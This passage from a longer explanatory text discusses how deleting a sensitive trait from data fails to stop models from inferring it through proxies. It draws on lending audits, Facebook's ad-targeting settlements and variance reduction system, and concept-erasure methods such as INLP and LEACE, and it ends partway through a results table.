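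A cruder method is to guess whichever value most of the proxies indicate. The table shows how often this guess is right as someone deletes more of the proxies.

| Proxies left | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 25 | 85% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 1 | 60% |

Deleting four of the 25 lowers the accuracy by only two percentage points. The company would have to delete 14 to get it down to 75 percent, and would lose all the information those 14 contain about repayment. Berke and colleagues found similar redundancy in Amazon purchases, where a small random share of the product categories was enough to predict gender.

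Real proxies are not independent. Suppose the 25 come in five sets of five, and the proxies in each set always agree because they all reflect the same thing, such as the neighborhood where a person shops. There are then really only five pieces of evidence, and the majority is right 68 percent of the time, not 85. Adding up the log-odds as if there were 25 would make the result far too confident, as it did with Robin's four friends. (Methods such as logistic regression avoid most of this error because they learn the weights jointly.)

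Correlation among the proxies makes the trait harder to recover, but it can also make deletion even less effective. If the company deletes four of the five proxies in one set, the fifth still carries all the information in that set, so the accuracy stays at 68 percent. Deleting the whole set would lower it to 65 percent.

Two variables can also together reveal a trait that neither reveals alone. Suppose members of a congregation go to one café on weekdays and another on weekends, while other people do the reverse, and each café is equally popular with both groups. Neither the café nor the day of the week is associated with membership, so checking each variable separately would miss that the combination reveals it.

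### When a model gains from reconstructing the trait

Training adjusts the lender's model only to predict who will default. Let Y be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and let X be everything in the borrower's record, which leaves out S. The best possible prediction from X is the default rate among people with that record:

E[Y | X] = E[Y | X, S=1] · P(S=1 | X) + E[Y | X, S=0] · P(S=0 | X)

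When the trait is deleted, a model's best prediction is an average of the default rates for people with and without it, weighted by how likely the person is to be in each group given their record. Suppose that among people with records like Anna's, 20 percent of those with the trait default and 10 percent of those without it do, and that the record makes the trait 95 percent likely. The best prediction is then 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 19.5 percent. A model given the trait would predict 20 percent for people who have it, so deleting the trait changes their prediction by half a percentage point.

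The next table repeats the calculation for records that reveal less.

| Probability of the trait, given the record | Blind prediction | Effect of deletion on people with the trait | Effect on people without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.5% | −0.5 points | +9.5 points |
| 50% | 15% | −5 points | +5 points |
| 20% | 12% | −8 points | +2 points |

For people who have the trait, deleting the attribute changes the prediction least where the proxies are strongest, which is where an observer would most expect deletion to help. At 95 percent, the prediction changes most for the few people whose records are misleading. If Anna doesn't share her piano teacher's religion, the blind model predicts 19.5 percent for her, while a model given her actual religion would predict 10 percent.

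Any method whose predictions are close to the best possible will produce roughly these numbers, whether it uses one variable or a thousand, and even if no part of the model represents religion.

If people with identical records default equally often with and without the trait, the two rates in the equation are equal, and their average doesn't depend on the weights. Reconstructing the trait then doesn't improve the model's predictions, however easily the data would allow it. This can be true even when the groups' overall default rates differ. Members of a congregation might default more often only because they have lower incomes, and if X includes income, religion adds nothing to the prediction. The model would still give members worse scores on average, but because of their incomes.

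Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly *because* it does so. This can happen unintentionally if the trait is "directly predictive", meaning that it contains information about the outcome that no other available data capture more directly.

Prince and Schwarcz's main example involves a relational proxy. Based on a model, a life insurer charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Prince and Schwarcz argue that the insurer is almost certainly discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, and membership would probably stop predicting claims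 once a model took genetic risk into account. But the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even though the higher price falls mostly on African Americans. Membership would be just as predictive after controlling for race, provided that variables such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

They also argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law bans the use of a directly predictive trait. If an insurer's model isn't given genetic tests or family history, they say, it will use television habits, spending or location instead, and banning the obvious proxies only shifts it to less obvious ones. This is too strong as a general claim. Training can exploit proxies when reconstructing the trait improves predictions, but only if the data contain adequate proxies and enough past cases to learn from. A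 model trained on shopping records can't infer a rare genetic variant that leaves no trace in anyone's shopping.

More data can also reduce the problem, as Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge for traits that are only indirectly predictive. For example, an employer might find that race predicts job performance only because it is correlated with having finished college. If the data includes who finished college, race adds nothing to the prediction. In the equation, richer data moves the probability of the trait closer to 0 or 1, which makes reconstruction easier, but it may also shrink the gap between the two default rates, which makes reconstruction less useful. Which effect is larger depends on the trait and the outcome, so it has to be measured.

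Whether a model relies on a deleted attribute also depends on what it predicts. Anna's lender predicts repayment. If a model were instead trained to imitate the decisions of past loan officers, and those officers were prejudiced, religion would help to predict their decisions even if it had no connection with repayment. Prince and Schwarcz set such cases aside by assuming that the training data are correctly collected and labeled.

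### Evidence from lending

The demonstration researchers repeat most often is to delete race from mortgage data and compare the predictions before and after. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, did this with data based on 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area. They trained a random forest on 2,000 simulated applicants, with about 50 variables each, and predicted the risk of default for 2,000 others. The predicted risk differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants, and much of the difference remained when they left out race. When they also left out the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

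Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults, because the original data recorded which applications succeeded, not who later defaulted. They assumed that race had no direct effect on default, so a model that had the other variables gained nothing by recovering race. The remaining differences in predictions came from other ways in which the groups differed, such as their finances, and can't be evidence that the model reconstructed race. The exercise shows that deleting race and its closest correlates does not equalize predictions. It was not built to test whether a real lender's model relies on race, and Gillis and Spiess warn readers not to treat the numbers as real-world findings.

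Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted actual defaults on American mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?*. They distinguish two ways in which replacing a traditional statistical model with machine learning can change how groups fare. The first is flexibility, since a more flexible model can learn, for example, that a large debt matters more when income is low. The second is what they call triangulation, in which the model infers an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the others. An analyst can separate the two by including race in both models. Neither model then needs to infer it, so any advantage machine learning still has must come from flexibility.

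They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new technology, and attributed the changes in disparity mainly to flexibility. Gillis and Spiess cite the same research as showing that leaving out race has little effect on predictions of default. That result alone could mean either that the model had recovered race from the other variables or that race added little once the model had them. The small role of triangulation favors the second explanation.

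This is reassuring about mortgages, but it is weaker evidence about Anna's lender, because ordinary mortgage records contain income, debts and property, not likes or payees. Adding hundreds of relational proxies could make race or religion much easier to recover, and the mortgage results don't rule out that recovering them would then be worthwhile.

A more recent audit, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), used much richer data on 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform gave the researchers every variable in its risk model but not the model's scores, so they trained a stand-in on the same variables. They then trained a second model that also used estimates of each borrower's race and gender. The AUC for predicting default barely changed, from 0.665 without these estimates to 0.667 with them.

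Deleting race and gender seems to make no difference when judged by AUC, which summarizes performance over all borrowers and can hide errors about particular groups. Coots and colleagues compared predicted with actual defaults and found that the blind model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. Adding the estimates of race and gender corrected both errors.

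Under the equation, a blind prediction for people with the trait is off by the gap between the two default rates multiplied by the probability, given the record, that a person does not have the trait. In the earlier example, the error is half a point when the record makes the trait 95 percent likely and five points when it makes it 50 percent likely. An error that persists for a whole group therefore suggests both that the trait adds information about default and that the model has recovered it only partly. So this lender's data did not let a modern model rebuild race and gender completely, even though doing so would have improved its predictions. The model may still have recovered them in part, which the audit did not measure.

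The audit's reliance on estimated traits is a weakness. The platform had not asked borrowers for their gender or race, so it had estimated gender from first names and race from surnames and places of residence. The second model was given these estimates, so some of the improvement could come from the link between a borrower's neighborhood and finances. Errors in the estimates may also have hidden part of the difference between groups.

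Some independent evidence supports the finding, however. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, as one would expect if the lender's own model made the same errors. Loans to Black borrowers also returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for the other groups, and loans to women returned 9.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for men.

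### Training with the trait and predicting without it

If proxies become useful because the trait is missing, one remedy is to include the trait during training. In *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed doing this and then averaging the trait out when the model makes predictions. They called the problem "classic omitted variable bias", a phrase that Prince and Schwarcz quote.

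This bias is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the true relationship is

default risk = a + b · x + c · S

where x is 1 for people who pay Anna's piano teacher and S is 1 for people with the trait. If the lender fits a model without S, the weight on x is no longer b. It becomes

b + c · [P(S=1 | x=1) − P(S=1 | x=0)]

Suppose piano lessons have no effect on default, so b is 0, and the trait raises the risk by 10 points. If 60 percent of the teacher's customers have the trait and 10 percent of other applicants do, a model trained without S adds 10 × 0.5, or 5 points, to the predicted risk of everyone who pays the teacher. A model trained with S assigns all 10 points to S and none to paying the teacher.

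At prediction time, the lender gives every applicant the same value of S, namely the average for the population. Written in the same form as the equation for the blind model, the prediction is

E[Y | X, S=1] · P(S=1) + E[Y | X, S=0] · P(S=0)

The two default rates stay the same, but the weights are now the base rates, so they no longer depend on the applicant's record. If 20 percent of applicants have the trait, the prediction for a person with Anna's record is 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 12 percent, compared with 19.5 percent from the blind model. The piano teacher and the caterer can still affect the prediction if they help predict repayment, but not as evidence of religion.

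This makes the predictions less accurate. People with the trait, whose risk is 20 percent, now look safer than they are, and people without it look slightly riskier than they are. Either the lender or the other borrowers have to pay for the difference. Prince and Schwarcz would see this as the purpose of banning the use of a directly predictive trait, since such laws are mainly meant to prevent certain outcomes for a group even when discrimination would be rational.

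Averaging removes only the part of the disparity that comes from variables standing in for the trait, so it doesn't equalize the groups either. If members of a congregation have lower incomes and income predicts default, they will still get worse scores.

Averaging out the trait also works worst where redundant encoding is strongest. To separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the proxies, the lender needs people with records like Anna's who don't have the trait. If the record makes the trait 95 percent likely, only about 50 of every 1,000 such people lack it, and at a risk of 10 percent about five of them will default. With so few cases, chance could easily make the measured rate 4 percent or 16 percent. Many machine-learning methods are also designed to keep weights small, so they may spread the trait's effect over the trait and its proxies. Averaging out the trait then removes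 only part of that effect.

A more practical obstacle is that the lender must know the trait for the people it trains on. American lending rules generally forbid it to ask, so the input ban meant to prevent discrimination also prevents this way of reducing it. The lender could infer the trait instead, as the platform in the audit did using names, but an inference ban would forbid that. Prince and Schwarcz propose, among other things, allowing or even requiring firms to collect data on membership in protected groups.

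### When blindness harms the people it should protect

Hiding the trait can sometimes hurt applicants, because a lender would treat their group better if its model included group membership. Gillis and Spiess describe how this could happen with credit scores. Minority borrowers may rely more on finance companies than on mainstream banks, and rating agencies may count that kind of credit against them. A minority borrower with a mediocre score would then be a better risk than a non-minority borrower with the same score.

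Suppose that a fifth of borrowers with a credit score of 600 belong to a minority, and that 10 percent of these minority borrowers default, compared with 20 percent of the others. A model that has only the score predicts 18 percent for everyone, so minority borrowers are charged for more risk than they pose. A model given group membership could put less weight on the score for them and predict 10 percent. A model without that attribute could do the same if it had good enough proxies, so redundant encoding would help the group here. A rule that removed every trace of membership would leave the prediction for minority borrowers at 18 percent.

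Women in the 2025 audit were in a similar position. Coots and colleagues estimate that including the traits would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. It would lower Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Excluding the traits therefore disadvantaged women and benefited Black borrowers at the same lender. Neither effect was visible from the list of inputs, and the researchers point out that American law would not allow the lender to use the model that corrected them.

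One compromise is to use the trait in training to aim for more equal outcomes, but withhold it when the algorithm makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley criticize this compromise in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). Gillis and Spiess describe them as arguing that using group membership openly can do more to equalize outcomes.

A model that can't see who belongs to a group can favor that group only by favoring whatever its members tend to have in common. Suppose a lender wants to approve more members of a congregation, and 60 of 100 members pay a certain choir director, as do 10 of 100 other applicants. The model might learn to add points for that payment. The extra points would go to 60 members and 10 outsiders, but not to the other 40 members. If the lender has a fixed number of loans to give, some of those 40 could lose a loan to an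 outsider who pays the director. The policy was meant to help them, but would leave them worse off because their records don't look typical of the group.

This objection applies less to Pope and Sydnor's method, which is meant to keep proxies from standing in for the trait and doesn't reward anyone for having them. But both approaches require data on who has the trait during training, so a lender that has deleted that data can't use either.

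## What happened when advertising platforms removed sensitive attributes?

In 2019 Facebook agreed that one of its advertising tools would no longer consider age, gender, religion and several other attributes when choosing who could see ads for housing, jobs and credit. Researchers could measure the effect of this input ban by buying ads with both the old and new versions of the tool.

Advertising affects people like Anna before any lender scores them. If her lender shows its offers only to people who resemble its best borrowers, and few of those borrowers share her religion, she may never learn that the loan exists.

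### From excluding groups to finding similar people

In 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers hide some of their ads from African Americans and others. Facebook guessed people's "ethnic affinity", as it called the category, from the pages and posts they had engaged with, and advertisers could pick these labels from a menu.

Taking a category off the menu has no effect on a *lookalike audience*, which an advertiser can build without naming any group. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, describe how it works:

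1. The advertiser uploads a source list, such as the email addresses or phone numbers of its customers, and Facebook matches these to user accounts.
2. Facebook looks for other users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list.
3. The advertiser chooses how large the new audience should be, from 1 to 10 percent of a country's population.

A simple tool of this kind could describe each user by component scores like those Kosinski and colleagues computed from Likes. It could then average the scores of the people on the list and pick the users whose scores are closest to that average. Facebook's real system is surely more complicated, but this one shows the problem. If most people on the list are men, the average will be close to other men's scores, even if no score is labeled "gender".

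The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 and settled a year later. For housing, employment and credit ads, the tool could still use a person's country, region, profession and field of study. It could no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, zip code or the "interested in" field, which Kosinski and colleagues had used to label men as gay. Facebook named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences.

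### How much of the skew remained

Sapiezynski and colleagues used public voter records to build source lists whose makeup they knew. The records include each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race. From each list of 10,000 voters, they created an ordinary lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience. They ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and got the viewers' gender and age from Facebook's reports.

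When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad in the lookalike audience and 91.2 percent in the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, men made up over 99 percent and over 95 percent, respectively. The share of women therefore differed between the two lists by about 95 percentage points with the lookalike tool, which used gender as an input, and by about 86 points with the Special Ad tool, which did not. The results for age were similar. With a list of 18- to 24-year-olds, viewers averaged about 22 years old with either tool.

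Facebook doesn't report viewers' race or politics, so the researchers measured how much lookalike audiences overlapped with lists of voters. For each group, they made a second, much larger list of up to 900,000 voters and used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach per day. In one example, the estimated reach was 81,000 for the large list of white voters and 397,000 for a lookalike audience. When the researchers excluded the white voters from the audience, its reach fell to 360,000. That drop of 37,000 was about 46 percent of the white list's reach.

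The table gives the share of each large list that appeared in the audience. The last column is the first share divided by the second.

| Source list | Tool | Same group | Other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
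| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

By this ratio, the Special Ad audiences were more skewed by race than the ordinary ones. That is probably a chance result of the particular lists used, because when the researchers repeated the race test with 20 lists per group, they found slightly less skew in the Special Ad audiences. They also warn that most people in these audiences were on none of their lists, so those people's race and politics are unknown.

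Unlike the other traits, race is not among the fields in the settlement, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since said it keeps no record of users' race. Both tools therefore probably picked up race from other data, and the settlement removed only some of the proxies for it, most obviously zip code.

An all-male list is an extreme test, because a model that searches for people similar to those on it is especially likely to reconstruct gender. For a more realistic test, the researchers acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated all 12,356,604 addresses with two to five letters before "@fb.com", the domain of Facebook's own employees, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to accounts. When they showed a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88 percent of its viewers were men, and 48 percent were men aged 25 to 34. For an audience built from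 random American phone numbers, the figures were 54 and 15 percent.

Sapiezynski and colleagues think Facebook removed the fields as it promised in the settlement, and that the result follows from redundant encoding in the remaining data.

### Skew that arises after targeting

Choosing an audience determines only who *may* see an ad. Each time one of these people opens the app, the platform decides which ad to show. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that the platform's choices can skew who sees an ad even when the advertiser targets very broadly. Both the advertiser's budget and the ad's content contributed significantly to the skew.

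The step works as an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which ads compete for each viewer:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this viewer is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0. The platform predicts a click rate of 3 percent for a typical man and 2 percent for a typical woman, so the ad is worth 6 cents for him and 4 cents for her. If the best rival ad is worth 5 cents for both, the platform would show the job ad to every man and the rival ad to every woman. Real predictions and rivals vary from person to person, which softens the effect, but an auction can turn a modest difference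 in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad. The predictions can differ by gender even when gender isn't an input, if people's past clicks differ by gender.

Prices can have a similar effect. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, for example, an ad with a small budget will reach mostly men, even if it interests both equally.

Sapiezynski and colleagues checked that this also happens with Special Ad Audiences. They used the audience built from random phone numbers, which they expected to be roughly balanced, and changed only the ad. Viewers of an ad for supermarket jobs were 72 percent women, mostly aged 35 and older. Viewers of an ad for artificial intelligence jobs were 66 percent men, and nearly all were under 35. Meta (2023) later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads are distributed between groups even without targeting by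 gender, age or zip code.

### Measuring the outcome and correcting it

The federal government had meanwhile brought its own case under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. Its June 2022 complaint challenged Facebook's targeting options, lookalike tools and delivery algorithms. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

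The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to withdraw both Special Ad Audiences and ordinary lookalikes from housing ads by the end of the year. Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which resembles an effect test. It compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, and reduces the differences between the two groups while the ad is running.

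VRS measures the gap separately for sex and for race:

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share of group g − delivered share of group g|

The delivered share is the group's share of the ad's *impressions*, the times Facebook displayed the ad. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If women and men each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but women get 60 percent of the ad's impressions and men get 40 percent, the variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Because the eligible share is based on ads seen, users who see more ads count for more. If an audience has equal numbers of women and men but women see 60 percent of all ads, perfect compliance means showing 60 percent of the ad's impressions to women.

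Users report their own sex. Meta estimates their race from surname and zip code using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. A strict ban on inferring sensitive traits would forbid that estimate.

When the gap is too wide, VRS raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers. According to Imana and colleagues, the module that chooses the adjustment receives a representation of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or gender. It learns which adjustment is likely to reduce the gap. This can only work if the representation contains some information about the viewer's group, through the same redundant encoding that undermined the input ban.

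The parties agreed on targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads with variance below 10 percent and below 5 percent. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved, checked the figures every four months. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions. It shows Guidehouse's results for the first period and for May to August 2024, the latter from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

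| Trait and limit on variance | First period: target | First period: achieved | Mid-2024: target | Mid-2024: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target as the targets rose, but in 2024 about one in seven of these ads still differed from its baseline on race by more than 10 percent.

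Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this is limited confirmation because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and had no data on individual viewers. It tested the rest of the process on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how sure Meta must be of someone's race before counting them in a group. Meta uses a cutoff of 50 percent, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

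### An independent test of the correction

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from the outside by running the same ad twice, once with a housing label, which switches VRS on, and once without it. They used six ads, including a hair product ad they expected to reach mostly Black women and a golf ad they expected to reach mostly white men. None of the six was for housing, because omitting the label from a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules. They repeated each comparison on three audiences, separately for race and gender, which made 36 pairs.

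The variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without VRS and below 10 percent in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5 percent. The variance for gender was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS, so there was less to reduce.

These results partly depend on how the researchers estimated the baseline. They couldn't see how many ads each group had received in the past month, so they used the average makeup of the viewers of their own VRS ads. This choice favors VRS, because ads that all reach a similar mix of people will be close to their own average whatever that mix is. But the change in who saw the ads doesn't depend on the baseline. Without VRS, 60 to 65 percent of the hair-product ad's audience was Black, compared with 43 to 44 percent when the ad had the housing label.

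With VRS, the same budget also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. Imana and colleagues call this leveling down, because the gap narrows without anyone gaining access. They also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost, which suggests that audiences can be balanced without this loss.

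### What the targets leave out

VRS measures only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act also covers religion, color, disability, family status and national origin. If Anna's religion affected which housing ads she saw, the compliance figures wouldn't show it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that VRS doesn't address combinations of traits either. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, who all see the same number of ads. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance for both sex and race.

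Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. Imana and colleagues give the example of an apartment ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, but 100 times as many men as women learn of the apartment.

Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta can leave out 19 percent of ads and still meet the 81 percent target for race. In public data on 2024 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 percent of ads accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. If impressions are spread across housing ads in the same way, Meta could meet the target while correcting only about a fifth of impressions. They say the settlement permits this but give no evidence that Meta did it.

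### Beyond the reach of the agreement

In October 2023 Meta extended VRS to American job and credit ads (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement didn't require this and set no targets for these ads. When Imana and colleagues relabeled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its audience was Black. That is closer to the result without VRS than to the result with the housing label, and the variance stayed above the 10 percent limit for housing. This suggests that the correction was weaker where no court supervised it, but the test used only one ad and three audiences, so it can't establish how VRS treats job ads in general.

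This matters for housing ads too, because the U.S. Department of Justice had said that court oversight would last only through June 27, 2026. The agreement's orders to Meta and the government's promise not to sue again over the same conduct applied only during its term. Unless the parties extended the agreement, any correction of housing ads since then has depended on Meta's own policy or the threat of a new lawsuit.

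A month before that date, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still barred lookalike audiences and targeting by gender or zip code for housing, employment and financial ads, but allowed customer lists. In *2024 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2024), Meta had announced that some of these lists would become ineligible in March 2025, and then that the change was delayed.

Automated targeting has also returned for these ads. In the undated blog post *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, marketer Jon Loomer reports that Meta now turns on Advantage+ Audience, its automated audience-finding tool, by default. He asks how such a tool could result in discrimination and says one would expect the opposite. The Special Ad Audiences audit suggests an answer, since that tool had no access to gender either, but a new test would be needed to show whether Advantage+ has the same effect.

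In Europe, where no such settlement applied, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender. The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Both cases drew on test ads placed by the campaign group Global Witness. The findings, which are not legally binding, concern the delivery step that Ali and colleagues described six years earlier.

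### Ads based on conversations with an assistant

Platforms have since made similar promises about conversations with AI assistants, a new source of data. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads, but not conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

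Meta's promise bars the use of certain topics as inputs, while OpenAI's limits where ads may appear. Keeping ads out of a conversation about diabetes does not by itself limit what a system infers about the user from other conversations.

A ban on topics has the same weakness as the 2019 ban on profile fields. Someone who asks an assistant for a halal butcher's opening hours and the price of flights to Jeddah has not discussed religion, and a filter for religious conversations might let both questions through. Checking that no ads appear beside conversations about religion would not show whether such questions affect the ads people see. To test that, an auditor could adapt the method used on Facebook and create pairs of accounts that differ only in such hints, then compare the ads they receive.

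## Can a trait be erased from a model's representations?

Removing gender from the inputs of Facebook's Special Ad tool did little, because the remaining data still revealed it. Engineers can instead try to remove a trait later, from the model's representation of each person, which is a list of numbers. If nothing in that list depends on religion, no later step can use religion, however many payees and likes went into the list.

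Researchers call removing a trait from a model's representations *concept erasure*. To test whether it worked, they train a new probe to predict the trait from the edited representations and check whether it beats chance. They also measure how well the model still does its task, since replacing every representation with zeros would remove the trait along with everything else.

### Training against an adversary

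In adversarial removal, three networks learn together. An encoder turns each input into a representation, a second network uses the representation for the task, and a third, the adversary, uses it to predict the trait. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

task loss − λ · adversary's loss

where each loss measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and λ sets how much the adversary counts. The encoder therefore improves when the task network does well and the adversary does badly.

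Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. In one task, a model predicted whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, which the researchers had deleted. The trait to be erased was the writer's race. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they partly measure dialect. The data had equal numbers of tweets for each combination of race and emoji type, so guessing either one would be right 50 percent of the time.

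Elazar and Goldberg could still predict race from an encoder's representations after adversarial training that seemed to have worked. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it predicted race with 56.0 percent accuracy. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7 percent. This is probably because the encoder had learned to defeat an adversary that was still changing, while the new classifier was trained on an encoder that no longer changed.

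The table shows accuracy in percent without and with adversarial training. The "mention" task was to predict whether a tweet had named another user.

| Task and trait | Task accuracy | New classifier's accuracy on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

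Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8 percent in the sentiment task, but with ten the model couldn't learn its task.

Some of this leakage may be specific to the dataset. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested the gender and age classifiers on other samples of tweets, blogs and reviews. Most did little better than chance, even on the encoder that had no adversarial training. The classifiers had mostly learned quirks of one dataset, so a test for leakage should use new people and preferably new sources. The follow-up didn't retest race, for which dialect provides a more general signal.

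In one example from Song and Shmatikov's *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020), a model trained only to tell women from men in photographs also learned to distinguish races. As in the earlier probing experiments on linguistic properties, the model represented something that didn't help with its task. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning, and they concluded that for some tasks, censoring the unwanted trait can't prevent it.

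### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the contest between networks with geometry. A linear classifier, like the simplest version of LINK, scores a representation x by a weighted sum, w·x, plus a constant. Its weights w define a direction, and only a person's position along that direction affects the score. The method removes that part of the representation:

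new x = x − (w·x ÷ w·w) · w

Suppose Anna's representation is (2, 1) and a religion classifier has weights w = (0.6, 0.8). Her score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Because w·w is 1, the formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Everyone else's score also becomes 0, so this classifier can no longer tell people apart by religion.

Other directions may still reveal the trait, so the method, *iterative nullspace projection*, repeats three steps:

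1. Train a linear classifier to predict the trait.
2. Remove its direction from every representation.
3. Train another classifier on what is left, and stop when none beats chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word embeddings, which are representations of single words. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words that lean male from words that lean female. After 35 rounds of removal, linear accuracy was 49.3 percent. Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. Linear accuracy was 54.4 percent after removing ten learned directions, but 80.7 percent after removing ten obvious ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she".

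A small neural network could still recover gender from the fully processed embeddings with 85.0 percent accuracy. The method had removed the gender information that linear classifiers can use, but a neural network can also use nonlinear patterns.

### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a simple condition for blocking linear classifiers. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group:

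average of x among people with the trait = average of x among people without it

One direction of the proof is simple. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average representation. So if two groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average in both.

LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change to the representations:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

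W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a trait with two values, LEACE removes only one direction and needs no repeated training.

Researchers have tested both methods on the same task, predicting people's professions from short online biographies after erasing gender. The gap in the table measures how much the classifier's performance differs between women and men in the same profession. For nurses, it is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier correctly labels as nurses. The table combines the gaps for all 28 professions.

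| Representation | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Ravfogel and colleagues | 80.9% | 0.184 |
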